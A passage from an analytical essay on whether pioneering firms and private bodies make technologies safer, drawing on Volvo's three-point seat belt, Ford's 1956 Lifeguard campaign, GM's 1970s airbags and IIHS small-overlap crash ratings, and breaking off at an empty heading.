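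So the model's result depends on whether leading on safety loses or gains customers, and only evidence from real markets can answer that. For years American car executives took Ford's 1956 advertising campaign for safety equipment as proof that safety doesn't sell.

With more firms, carelessness can be profitable even if customers are indifferent. One careless firm does 5 of damage in total, which two firms share. If ten firms shared it equally, the careless one would bear only 0.5 and come out 1.5 ahead. For care to be more profitable, careful firms would then have to gain customers, or governments would have to step in. And if the accidents mostly hurt bystanders, who don't buy the product and can't easily sue, much of the harm never reduces any firm's profits.

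The game also treats its rules as fixed, which is its main weakness as an argument against single organizations. An organization can change the rules, and so the outcome, without winning as a player. Customers can reward care only if they can see it, so a body that tests products and publishes the results can change which way customers move. A firm that finds a cheaper safeguard can cut the cost of care from 2 to 1. That would lower the gain from skipping care from 3.5 under the original rules to 2.5, so a smaller penalty would be enough to deter it.

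### Momentum

Hughes, who wrote the history of London's electricity, came to a position between the two camps. In work on power systems from the 1980s and 1990s, Hughes argued that people shape a technological system while it is young, and that the system increasingly shapes them as it grows. This is called *technological momentum*. According to *Momentum*, a large system tends to keep going in the same direction once the people in charge have made and carried out the basic decisions.

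Momentum is broader than the lock-in that kept typists on QWERTY. Besides trained users and costly equipment, a power system has companies, agencies and engineering schools whose work depends on it. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) quotes Hughes's remark that such organizations "shape and are shaped by the technical core of the system". A newcomer with a better design has to win over both the people who buy the old design and the people who teach it.

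Nuclear reactors show how open a technology's design can be at the start. During the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, engineers from the DuPont company wanted to cool the plutonium-producing reactors with helium or air. The physicist Leo Szilard wanted liquid bismuth, and another physicist, Eugene Wigner, recommended water, which was chosen. Hughes thinks professional background strongly influenced which coolant each person favored. A few people in a few meetings could plausibly have changed the direction of the work. Twenty years later, when the Navy's reactors were running and companies were extending their design, only a government could have changed it.

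Momentum isn't simply a matter of age, though. A growing system keeps breaking in new places, and every break is an opening. When shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors, the magnetic fields disturbed ships' compasses. The inventor Elmer Sperry and several others responded with the gyrocompass, which works from the earth's rotation and ignores magnetism. Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product it had invested in, and so often had to set up a company as well as invent the device. Shipping was anything but a young industry by then, and a small firm could still change how ships found their way. (Since several inventors had the same idea, Sperry's own effect on the date was probably modest.)

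Large systems can also lose momentum. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, add the three phases in their title to those Hughes described. If they are right, an organization that missed a technology's early years may get another chance when the system comes under attack or starts to shrink.

### Acting before anyone knows the harm

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, explains why it is hard to act early, even if influence is greatest then. While a technology is new, changing it is cheap, but nobody knows enough about its harms to say what to change. By the time the harms are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*.

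Arthur's model of two competing designs gives a rough idea of what it costs to intervene. If an organization acts when the designs are even and does not know which is safer, it will back the safer one half the time. That design already had a 50 percent chance of winning, so on average the spending buys no safety. If the organization waits until it is certain, and the dangerous design leads by 80 adopters by then, it pays more than thirty times as much.

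Dafoe is pessimistic for similar reasons. To steer a technology toward a safer path, someone has to see two workable paths and predict where each leads. Just knowing the next workable step is valuable enough to start a business on, so rivals are probably looking for it too. Predicting the consequences is even harder, because each path leads to further inventions with effects of their own.

The dilemma, like lock-in, is much less severe for an added device such as a seat belt than for a reactor's basic design. Car crashes obviously injured people, so a car maker could act without much foresight. Reactor engineers, however, had to choose a coolant long before they had any record of serious accidents.

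Collingridge's remedy was to favor technologies that stay easy to correct, and to keep looking for signs of error after choosing one. This is easier for a pioneer than predicting the harm. A firm can leave room for a later safeguard, or avoid contracts that commit it to one design for thirty years, without knowing what will go wrong. But flexibility costs money, and a rival that doesn't pay for it may reach the market first.

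## Would the three-point seat belt have spread without Volvo?

The three-point seat belt is probably the most cited example of one company making a whole technology safer. Volvo made it standard in 1959 and let competitors use the patent, and today almost every new car has one. This case is easier to test than the Navy's choice of reactor because American government statisticians have spent decades estimating how many lives belts save.

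### What Bohlin improved

When a car hits something, the people inside keep moving until something stops them. A belt ties them to the car's structure, so they slow down while the front crumples instead of hitting the steering wheel a moment later. It also keeps them in the car. In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a review for NHTSA, Kahane (2015) estimated that people who are ejected are nearly four times as likely to die.

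The lap belts that some American makers offered in the 1950s were good at preventing ejection. They did less in a head-on crash, where the head and chest swing forward over the strap. Kahane estimates that for people in the front seats of cars, lap belts cut the risk of death in frontal crashes by 22 percent and three-point belts cut it by 50 percent. Across all types of crash, the figures are 27 and 45 percent.

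Volvo first tried a two-point belt, a single diagonal strap, and its cars had anchorages for one from 1957. The buckle lay against the ribcage, where it could damage the organs. In its history of the belt, Volvo says that a relative of Gunnar Engellau, the company's president, died in a crash partly because of the two-point belt's faults. In 1958 Engellau hired Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab, and asked him for a better belt.

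Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven patented a three-point belt in the United States in 1955, before Bohlin designed Volvo's, as Howe recounts in a history of Connecticut's belt laws. Their belt combined lap straps with a diagonal one in a Y shape. Bohlin's has one strap across the pelvis and another across the chest, forming a V that meets low beside the hip. It stays in place under load, and the wearer can fasten it with one hand. Volvo calls this "geometrical perfection rather than a cutting-edge innovation", which seems fair. The idea of a three-point belt didn't depend on Bohlin, but a version that people would put up with might have taken longer without him. By Volvo's account, no other car maker had yet made belts of any kind standard.

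### The free patent and the 28,000 accidents

Bohlin applied for a Swedish patent on August 29, 1958, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history by the German patent office (DPMA). Volvo put the belt in two models for the Nordic countries in 1959 and in its cars for the United States and other markets in 1963.

The usual story is that Volvo then gave the patent away, but accounts differ on when. Volvo says it opened the patent to all car makers "immediately", while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* seems to place the decision around 1963, once every Volvo had the belt. Bohlin's American patent dates only from July 1962, so for American makers the two dates are about a year apart. Neither account quotes a licence, so it is unclear whether Volvo formally gave up its rights or just never asked anyone to pay.

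Volvo also supplied evidence. At an American conference on car crashes in 1967, Bohlin presented a statistical analysis of 28,000 accidents, focusing on how much belts helped the people wearing them. According to Lemelson-MIT, he claimed that the three-point belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75 percent and had already saved thousands of lives.

Both claims seem to overstate the belt's average effect. "As much as" describes the best case. Kahane, discussing other early studies, also explains why simple comparisons of belted and unbelted people tend to overstate the benefit of belts. Careful drivers are more likely to buckle up, and they have milder crashes. Unbelted people who are unhurt may say that they were wearing a belt. Deaths are also rare, so even a large file of accidents contains few of them. Bohlin was also assessing his own invention for the company that sold it.

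Later researchers got around most of these problems with *double-pair comparison*. They studied crashes that killed a car's driver, front passenger or both, and used the passenger's fate to measure how bad the crash was. In American crashes from 1977 to 1985, the ratio of driver to passenger deaths was 0.98 (16,503 to 16,786) when neither wore a belt and 0.49 (288 to 589) when only the driver wore a three-point belt, so the belt halved the driver's risk. Passengers gain less, which lowers the average reduction to 45 percent. From 1986 the same method gave results of over 60 percent because new laws gave survivors a reason to lie about having worn a belt, so misreporting alone can evidently add 15 points.

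Kahane's yearly estimates of the lives saved by seat belts of every type in the United States total only about 1,200 by the end of 1967, rather than thousands. Swedes may have worn belts more often, but Sweden had a tiny fraction of America's cars.

### Fourteen years to reach every new American car

If Volvo's example drove the spread of the belt, rivals should have copied it soon after it became free to use. Something like this may have happened in Sweden. DPMA says more than three-quarters of new cars there had belts by 1961, which is surely a larger share than Volvo sold. But that figure covers belts of all kinds, and without a 1958 figure to compare it with, it is hard to say how much Volvo changed.

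In the United States, state governments began requiring seat belts before Volvo's belt arrived there. Wisconsin required lap belts in the front seats of new cars in 1961, and by 1964 about half the states had laws on belts or their anchorages. The first federal standard took effect in January 1968. It required lap belts at every seat, plus shoulder belts in the front seats if a dummy wearing only a lap belt could hit the frame above the windshield. As a result, most new cars got shoulder belts.

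The belts that carmakers chose in 1968, when the American rule took effect, are the best evidence about Volvo's influence. Volkswagen made three-point belts standard that year, and so, apparently, did Audi, BMW and Mercedes. The American makers, and apparently the Japanese ones, fitted a separate shoulder belt alongside the lap belt. Volvo had been selling its design in America for five years and let other makers use it without charge, yet the biggest car companies in the world didn't adopt it. The patent didn't stop them, unless they doubted that the offer was real. The German makers switched nine years after Volvo but in the same year as the rule, so the rule probably determined when they switched, and Volvo at most influenced the design.

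Separate lap and shoulder belts were a failure because only 15 to 25 percent of the people who fastened the lap belt also fastened the shoulder belt. From September 1973, NHTSA required a single joined belt for the outer front seats of new cars, unless the car had automatic protection such as air bags. Almost everyone who buckled up was then protected by both straps, and at least as many people buckled up as had with lap belts alone. Kahane thinks the most important reason the public accepted the new belt was the locking retractor, a reel that lets the strap out when the wearer leans forward and locks in a crash. The retractor was a later addition to Bohlin's design.

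Lemelson-MIT says that Bohlin's 1967 paper helped inspire the American requirement. The paper can't have prompted the first federal standard, which officials proposed in December 1966 and which didn't require three-point belts. It may have influenced the 1973 rule, but the low use of separate shoulder belts would have been reason enough to adopt that rule.

### Belts that few people wore

The 1973 rule also required cars that would not start until the people in front had buckled up. NHTSA dropped that part in October 1974, after little more than a year. Every new American car now had a good belt, and most people ignored it. Kahane's report gives these figures for the United States:

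| Year | People wearing belts in front | Lives saved by all types of belt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1976 | 19% | 755 |
| 1982 | 11% | 657 |
| 1984 | 14% | 1,151 |
| 1987 | 42% | 5,075 |
| 1994 | 58% | 9,125 |
| 2004 | 80% | 16,307 |
| 2012 | 86% | 15,485 |

The percentages up to 1987 are for drivers in 19 cities, and the later ones come from a national survey that included front passengers. Even so, they show that belt use fell between 1976 and 1982, while cars with three-point belts were replacing older ones, and rose when states began to require people to wear belts. The first such law, New York's, took effect in December 1984, and 29 states had one by 1987. In those three years, the number of lives saved more than quadrupled.

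The Australian state of Victoria had made wearing belts compulsory in 1970. West Germany required belts in new cars from 1974 and required people to wear them from 1976, but at first there was no penalty, and about 60 percent of people complied. After the country introduced a 40-mark fine in August 1984, more than 90 percent did. Belt use without a fine was therefore about two-thirds of what it was with one, so the American figures may exaggerate how much belt use in other countries depends on enforcement.

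Kahane estimates that belts saved 329,715 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012, but only about 12,000 of them, or 3.6 percent, before 1985. Some of the people saved later would have buckled up even without the laws. If belt use had stayed at 14 percent, belts might have saved about 2,500 people in 2012, a sixth of the actual number. That figure may be too high, because the last people to buckle up tend to take the most risks. According to NHTSA's *Occupant Protection*, 51 percent of vehicle occupants killed in American crashes in 2020 were unrestrained. At least five-sixths of the benefit in 2012 therefore seems to have depended on the laws and the accompanying campaigns.

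### What counts as voluntary

To separate what car makers did by choice from what the rules made them do, NHTSA's Kahane credits a saved life to voluntary equipment if the car was built before the relevant standard took effect, or if no standard ever required the improvement. Safety technologies saved a total of 385,408 car occupants from 1960 to 2012, and by this definition voluntary equipment accounts for 12 percent of them.

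Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, assume that without a rule requiring a device, the share of new cars that had it would have stayed forever at its level just before NHTSA proposed the rule. If 30 percent of cars had the device in that year and all of them have it two years later, they count 30 percent of the later cars as voluntary and 70 percent as the result of the rule. This method puts the voluntary share of the benefits for passenger cars at 39 percent. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since the later one covers 1968 to 2019 and measures the money value of deaths, injuries and damage, but the choice of definition probably explains much of the gap.

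Whether a safety improvement counts as voluntary also affects who gets public credit for it. In its press release for these results, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, NHTSA credited its standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths and with $17.3 trillion in benefits. Simons and colleagues class 37 percent of that sum as voluntary.

Neither definition isolates what a pioneer achieved. Kahane's voluntary category includes lap belts that state laws required. Simons and colleagues assume that a device would never have spread further without a federal rule, so they credit the rule with any copying that would have happened anyway. The choice of definition hardly matters for three-point belts in the United States, because Kahane names only Volvo and a few German makers as having made them standard in cars before the 1973 rule. Either definition would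 attribute nearly all the benefit to that rule.

### How many years, and how many lives

Volvo's own customers gained the most time. If they would otherwise have waited until the German makers switched in 1968, Nordic buyers got the belt nine years early and American buyers got it five years early.

For everyone else, Volvo probably brought the belt forward by between zero and six years. The answer is zero if NHTSA would have required a joined belt by 1973 anyway, once it saw that people ignored the separate ones. Griswold and DeHaven had already shown that one belt could hold both the hips and the chest. The upper figure comes from the almost six years between the first requirement for shoulder belts and the requirement for joined ones. Without Volvos and Volkswagens on American roads to learn from, officials might have needed that long again to find a belt that people would wear. If minutes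 from Volkswagen or NHTSA showed that Volvo's belt was the reason for their choice, the estimate would move toward six years.

By the simple timing calculation, a six-year delay would have caused as many extra deaths as belts prevented in the latest six years, or about 94,000 in the United States for the six years up to 2012. This holds only if the laws on wearing belts would also have come six years later, which is unlikely. Those laws came eleven years after the 1973 rule, as part of a different argument, about automatic protection such as air bags or belts that fasten themselves. In July 1984 NHTSA ordered car makers to phase in automatic protection, and at the same time the agency and the car makers began campaigning for state belt laws.

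If those laws had come on schedule, the delay would have affected only cars built between about 1973 and 1979, which would have had separate lap and shoulder belts. Most people who buckled up in them would have worn only the lap belt, which cuts the risk of death by 27 percent instead of 45, so they would have lost two-fifths of their protection. Belts saved about 8,500 Americans from 1974 to 1984, and two-fifths of that is 3,400. This figure is too high for those years, because many of the 8,500 were in older or newer cars. But the affected cars were still on the road in the late 1980s, when far more people buckled up. A fair guess is that the whole delay would have cost around 5,000 lives, or less than 2 percent of the lives belts saved in the United States up to 2012.

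The true figure could be higher if states would have hesitated to require a clumsier belt, because Volvo's design would then also have helped bring in the laws sooner. But comfort doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, since American legislators let people leave three-point belts unfastened for more than a decade.

Some accounts credit Volvo's belt with saving a million lives, while Volvo, in its own history, claims "many hundreds of thousands". A million is believable as a worldwide total for all seat belts, since belts had saved 330,000 lives in the United States alone by 2012 and were saving about 15,000 more a year. But it far overstates Volvo's effect, because it includes everyone who would have had a similar belt a few years later and everyone who buckled up only because the law required it. If the American estimate held everywhere, Volvo's decision would account for fewer than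 20,000 of the million. Its share may well be larger in Sweden, where belts were common long before American regulators required them.

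## Can one car maker keep a safety lead?

Volvo never had to give up its seat belt, but Ford in 1956 and General Motors (GM) in the mid-1970s, both far bigger companies, each introduced a safety device ahead of their competitors and then backed away from it. Executives blamed customers both times, but the sales records only partly support that explanation.

### Ford's safety campaign

Nash Motors had tried belts first, putting them in 40,000 cars in 1949. A year later, it found that people had used only 1,000 of them. Ronan's *Seat Belts* (1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, points out that nobody had yet paid for a serious effort to explain belts to the public. Many drivers believed they were safer if a crash threw them clear of the car.

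Ford's engineers began studying crash injuries in 1951. In 1955 they compared crashes of 81 cars with belts to similar crashes of 81 similar cars without them, and found about 60 percent fewer injuries with belts. GM disagreed, and its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired an industry committee that called it "unethical" to recommend belts until more was known. Gandelot was impressed by a study in which researchers used window-washers' belts to strap drugged dogs into a cage, then dropped the cage. Ford and Chrysler rejected the committee's report, and the industry association never published it.

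Ford launched its "Lifeguard" package in September 1955, on its 1956 models. The standard features were stronger door latches, a steering wheel with a deeply recessed hub and a mirror less likely to shatter. Seat belts and a padded dashboard cost extra. Ford was unsure how buyers would react to belts, and putting five in every car would have cost over $37 million a year. It raised its advertising budget by 30 percent to about $21.8 million and set aside a third of that to promote safety. In one television test, a crane lifted a car by its seat belt.

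For a few months, competition seemed to be pushing car makers to improve safety. GM had said it wouldn't offer belts, but by late fall it was offering them as an option. Ronan credits Ford's advertising, although GM was also the last big maker to offer belts, since Chrysler had announced them in April and American Motors had them too. But early in 1956 Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, rated the belts for GM's Chevrolets and Pontiacs "not acceptable".

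Chevrolet pulled ahead of Ford in late December. In late January Ford's top managers ordered the public relations department to play down safety and promote performance and styling, and the new advertisements appeared in March. By late summer Ford's advertising no longer mentioned safety. But Ford kept the Lifeguard name and features until at least the 1959 models, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*.

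### Did safety fail to sell?

Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* calls the package "a miserable failure". Ford's factory sales did fall by 25.5 percent in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6 percent. These are the shares of the American market that Ronan gives:

| | 1955 | 1956 | 1957 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ford, all brands | 27.6% | 28.4% | 30.4% |
| Ford brand only | 21.9% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
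| Chevrolet | 22.8% | 26.3% | 24.3% |

Ford gained market share in 1956, but Chevrolet gained more, and Ford's managers were watching Chevrolet. GM's total share hardly changed, so Chevrolet's gain came mostly at the expense of GM's other brands. Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had barely changed its own, which is enough to explain the gap.

The figures rule out a disaster, but they are consistent with a safety campaign that helped a little, hurt a little or did nothing. Ronan goes too far in concluding from them that safety sold well, because most of 1956 came after the retreat. In February, before the new advertisements appeared, Ford's share was around 27 percent, slightly below its 1955 level. It reached about 28.5 percent by the end of the model year, and in 1957, with styling and performance back at the center of its advertising, the Ford brand overtook Chevrolet.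 Some Ford executives thought the safety campaign had sold 200,000 more cars than the company expected in a bad year, but nobody can check that without knowing how a campaign about styling would have done with the same cars.

Orders for belts are better evidence, since customers had to pay for them. Three figures circulate:

- One in seven buyers, or 14 percent, comes from a Ford press release of November 1956, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader later quoted.
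- The figure of 11.2 percent comes from Paul Halpern's 1972 Harvard dissertation on the politics of car safety.
- About 2 percent appears in some popular accounts, but its origin is unclear and nothing in Ronan's history supports it.

Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, told Congress in 1956 that demand had far exceeded expectations and that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day. We can use that rate to check the percentages. The division had about 1.47 million customers. If 11.2 percent of them ordered belts, two to a car, Ford needed about 330,000 buckles, or eleven months' supply at that rate. At 2 percent, it would have needed fewer than 60,000, or two months' supply. The true figure is probably close to 11 percent. The press release's figure may be higher because it counted orders that Ford couldn't fill.

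Eleven percent of Ford's 1956 buyers ordered seat belts, a good start for a new option. Only 4 percent of Ford's customers had ordered power steering in its first year, and 6 percent had ordered tinted glass. Padding, which needed no buckling, went into 45 percent of 1956 Fords. Safety features did sell that year, but almost nine in ten buyers turned belts down, and sales alone were nowhere near making them normal.

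### Did General Motors make Ford stop?

Several critics of the industry believed that GM forced Ford to back down from its safety campaign. In Nader's account, a GM executive telephoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object to the campaign, with the approval of GM's president. GM executives also appealed to former colleagues who had moved to Ford, including its chairman, Ernest Breech. They argued that talk of crashes would put people off driving and hurt every car maker.

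This may well have happened, but the details come almost entirely from Nader, who was campaigning against the industry. Ronan cites two dissertations for the general claim but only Nader for the calls. Ford's retreat could also have happened without GM's pressure. Many of Ford's older managers, and those who had come from GM, had resisted the campaign from the start because they too thought that mentioning accidents lost sales, and Chevrolet's lead gave them their chance. A Ford memo from January 1956 that gave GM's complaint as the reason would settle the matter.

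### The 200,000 deaths

Ronan writes that Ford's reversal delayed action on car safety for almost a decade. Ford had estimated that belts in all vehicles would cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 20,000. On that estimate, Ronan writes, ten years without belts meant 200,000 unnecessary deaths.

The sum assumes that every vehicle would have had belts from the first day and that everyone would have worn them. It also exaggerates what a lap belt can do. Many of the 40,000 were pedestrians or others whom a belt couldn't help. Kahane counts 28,183 deaths among people in cars and light trucks in 1960. If lap belts cut the risk of death by 27 percent, universal use would have prevented about 7,600 of those deaths.

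Few people would have worn the belts, though. When IIHS observed drivers of 1968 to 1971 cars, which had belts, only 16 percent in large metropolitan areas and 9 percent in small cities wore them. If 15 percent of people had worn belts, they would have saved about 1,100 lives a year rather than 7,600. New cars take about a decade to replace old ones, so on average only half the cars on the road would have had belts, and fewer than 6,000 lives would have been saved over the ten years. Belts that people bought anyway saved about 1,200 by the end of 1967, so the delay led to perhaps 5,000 deaths, a fortieth of the usual figure.

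Even this puts too much blame on Ford, because it is based on the assumption that all car makers would have made seat belts standard if Ford had kept advertising them, even though Ford itself sold them only as an option.

### General Motors changes sides

An airbag protects people who don't buckle up. When sensors detect a severe frontal crash, gas fills a folded bag within about 40 milliseconds, before the person hits the wheel or dashboard. GM had fought seat belts, but by 1970 it was the American car maker most enthusiastic about airbags. Its president, Edward Cole, an engineer, strongly backed them.

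GM also expected a law, because the government had announced in 1969 that it would require *passive restraints*, which in practice meant airbags or automatic belts. In *GM and air bag decade delay*, IIHS says that GM promised in 1970 to make airbags available on all its cars by the 1975 model year. GM later planned for 100,000 cars with airbags in the 1974 model year and a million in 1975.

Its rivals preferred to stop the rule. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) describes a meeting in April 1971 at which Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, then Ford's president, complained to President Nixon about the cost of safety rules, especially those on airbags. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman later testified that Nixon told him to have the airbag regulations stopped. Albaum was an insurance executive and a director of IIHS, which supported the study, but this part draws on White House papers and sworn testimony.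 The government delayed the passive restraint rule from 1973 to 1975, and then delayed it again.

GM took part in this lobbying too. In June 1973 Cole asked the government to defer the passive restraint rule indefinitely, arguing that officials hadn't settled on a test dummy in time and that GM needed longer to phase airbags in. GM had planned for a million cars with airbags when it expected them to become compulsory, but it then cut its plans to 50,000 for 1974 and 100,000 for 1975. Once airbags were only an option, it sold about 10,000 cars with them in three years, all large Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs.

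GM charged from $181 for airbags on a 1974 Buick to $300 on a 1976 Cadillac. After adjusting for inflation, that was at least three times what Ford's customers had paid for a pair of seat belts. GM said it still lost $250 on each system, on top of the $60 million it had spent on the project. The 1973 oil crisis had also cut demand for the large cars that offered airbags.

GM surveyed 475 buyers of full-size 1975 Oldsmobiles. About two-thirds had some idea that airbags were available, 11 percent had considered them and 3 percent had bought them. Only 1 percent said they would have a great deal of interest in an airbag at $300, but about a third said so at $100. A difference that large suggests that price put off more people than the airbag itself did, although survey answers are a poor guide to what people will buy.

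Many buyers also got little encouragement to choose airbags. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter who tried to buy a car with one in 1976 met resistance, and the paper found that dealers often talked customers out of it. When the paper asked Cole, by then retired, whether GM had tried to create a desire for airbags, he said no. In 1979 E. M. Estes, Cole's successor, admitted that the company "didn't really push" them. Invention & Technology finds the charge of sabotage bizarre, given how much GM had invested. Booz, Allen and Hamilton reviewed GM's documents and interviewed dealers and consumers for a NHTSA study, *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983). According to Albaum, the study blamed uncommitted dealers and consumer worries that GM's market research had missed, and found no lack of commitment at GM itself. That seems the most likely account,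 even though GM did very little to sell the airbags it had spent $60 million engineering.

### What happened in the crashes

The airbags mostly worked, but not well enough to end doubts about them. By April 1976 they had gone off in 89 crashes or other incidents, in which four people died and 20 had moderate or severe injuries. One of the dead was an infant lying unrestrained on the front seat, and in two other cases the crash had destroyed the passenger compartment.

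Invention & Technology reports that GM's investigators found 8 to 21 percent fewer serious injuries among drivers in frontal crashes. Severe injuries among front passengers fell by an estimated 16 percent, but lesser injuries such as bruises and fractures rose by about 34 percent, often because the bag struck someone sitting too close. A later review of the worst cases, *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System* (1988), found that many serious injuries had occurred in minor or moderate crashes that left the passenger compartment intact. All these percentages are uncertain. In *Air Bag Update*, Smith (1977) counted about 11,000 cars and 400 million miles of driving, including GM's trial fleet, and warned that this was too little data for valid statistical conclusions.

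GM's engineers had their own reasons for caution. In 1973 four of them reviewed 706 crash deaths and judged that airbags alone would have prevented 18 percent, and lap and shoulder belts 31 percent if people had worn them. For someone who buckled up, an airbag was an expensive extra. But most people didn't buckle up, so GM asked for laws that would make them. It stopped selling airbags after the 1976 model year. Suppliers had already halted production work for lack of orders, and one, Allied Chemical, said it wouldn't resume on any real scale without a federal mandate.

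### How airbags became compulsory

In December 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, said that airbags worked and were affordable. But he declined to require them because he thought most Americans wouldn't accept them, and he feared a repeat of the revolt against cars that wouldn't start until people buckled up. The next administration ordered passive restraints, and the one after that canceled the order. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the cancellation was "arbitrary and capricious", according to ELR's summary of the case, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States v. State Farm* (1983). The justices objected partly because the agency had dropped the whole standard without properly considering a requirement for airbags alone.

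The government responded in 1984 by ordering car makers to phase in passive restraints over four years from September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief. They could still choose between airbags and automatic belts, and most at first saw little reason to pay for airbags. Mercedes-Benz had brought airbags back in its 1984 models, as a supplement to belts. Ford offered a driver's airbag as an $815 option on some 1986 cars, but put about as much effort into selling it as GM had. Nader reported a survey of 45 Ford dealers in which none mentioned airbags when asked about safety options.

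By 1990 Chrysler had broken the pattern by making driver airbags standard in every car it built, and Iacocca, now its chairman, was praising them in television commercials. Buyers had meanwhile tried automatic belts. Some of these ran on a motorized track, and people still had to fasten a separate lap belt by hand, which many didn't do. Given the choice, customers preferred an airbag and an ordinary belt, even at a higher price. Chrysler's rivals hurried to replace their automatic belts with airbags, and suppliers struggled to keep up.

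In 1991 Congress told NHTSA to require airbags for both front seats, phased in from 1996 to 1998. According to Invention & Technology, the market was already moving that way. Chrysler may have sped up its rivals' adoption of airbags by a few years, but hardly more, because they already had to install either airbags or automatic seat belts, and customers disliked the belts, which were cheaper. GM's effect is harder to date. Modern airbags descend from its system, so later makers began with a working design, but nobody in the United States could buy a new car with airbags for eight years after 1976.

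### Customers, rivals or managers?

Ford's main obstacle in 1956 was its managers' belief that advertising safety was hurting sales. Customers hadn't rejected the campaign, and rivals had started to offer seat belts themselves. But Chevrolet was outselling Ford, and the managers blamed the safety message because it was the most unusual part of their advertising. Competition gave them little time, and they changed the advertising after four months.

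Customers were an obstacle for GM. An expensive option in a shrinking class of large cars would have sold slowly even if dealers had been keen to sell it. GM might have sold many more at a lower price. Mass production could have lowered the price, but it depended on either a mandate or confidence in future demand. Ford and Chrysler fought the mandate, and GM asked for delay. Few people had that confidence, even in government. Albaum thinks that Coleman and the head of NHTSA somewhat overestimated how much the public would resist.

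Managers were sometimes right about customers, though. According to Nader, GM's director of automotive safety engineering told NHTSA in 1977 that most customers wouldn't accept any automatic belt GM had seen. Customers later confirmed this by choosing airbags instead. The managers' mistake was to treat resistance to one device at one price as resistance to safety in general. Chrysler could test that belief while risking less money than Ford or GM had, because by then every maker had to fit some passive restraint. The added cost of an airbag was only the difference between its cost and that of the automatic belt Chrysler would otherwise have had to install.

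## Can a private body make a whole industry safer?

Ford in 1956 and General Motors in the 1970s asked customers to pay for protection they couldn't see working. Buyers then had almost no way to compare how two cars would hold up in a crash. Since 1995, IIHS, the insurers' institute behind the automatic braking pledge, has published crash ratings that let buyers make that comparison.

According to IIHS-HLDI's *Who we are*, three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959 to support other people's safety work, and it became an independent research organization about ten years later. Its funders now include more than 100 insurers, which together write 94 percent of America's private car liability premiums, according to IIHS-HLDI's *Membership*. IIHS has no legal power over car makers. It crash-tests their cars, rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and gives awards to models that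 do well enough.

### One corner of the car

IIHS's original test, called *moderate overlap*, imitates a head-on crash in which two cars overlap by 40 percent of their width. By 2012 nearly every new car earned a good rating on the test, but people in those cars were still dying in frontal crashes. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers involved only the outer edge of the car's front, as when a car clips a tree.

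That year IIHS added the *small overlap* test, in which the outer 25 percent of the car's front on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The barrier often misses the rails that normally absorb a frontal crash, so the cabin has to withstand most of the energy. Engineers measure how far the structure pushed into the cabin, read the instruments in the dummy, and judge how well the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. At first only about 10 percent of cars earned a good rating and 40 percent were rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). By 2023 virtually every car IIHS tested was rated good.

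The test covered only the driver's side for its first five years, so comparing it with the passenger's side helps show whether cars were improving anyway.

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that by June 2016, 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles since the test began, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. IIHS also crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver's-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The crash pushed the RAV4's structure 13 inches further into the cabin than the driver's-side crash had, and the door came open.

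The difference between the two sides of a RAV4 is better evidence than anything in the histories of Volvo, Ford or GM. Both sides have the same maker, engineers, buyers and federal standards, so customer demand or general progress should have strengthened both.

IIHS also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and both did well enough for a good rating. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that many models are sold worldwide, and countries where the driver sits on the right test that side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it tested only the left side. Several car makers had evidently strengthened only the corners that would be crash-tested.

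Seven SUVs is a small sample, though, and the supports for the steering wheel and pedals help to brace the driver's side. The Buick Encore was equally strong on both sides and missed a good rating only because the dummy's head slid between two airbags. IIHS had also encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that meant they could improve more models quickly. Some may have planned to fix the passenger side later, so the gap after four years doesn't show that they never would have.

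Passenger-side results improved after IIHS said it might start rating that side. In the first official round, ten of 13 midsize cars earned a good rating and none had a marginal or poor structure, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). These were different models from the SUVs, and their better airbags also seemed designed for a test the government was considering, but the timing fits IIHS's announcement.

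A rating system can get makers to fix what it measures but still let them neglect the rest. More than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, while some makers were strengthening only the driver's side. IIHS has dealt with this by finding a new weakness each time most cars pass the old test. Consumer Reports' *15 cars earn 2018 IIHS Top Safety Pick Plus rating* attributes much of IIHS's influence to repeatedly raising the requirements for its top award.

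### Do better ratings save lives?

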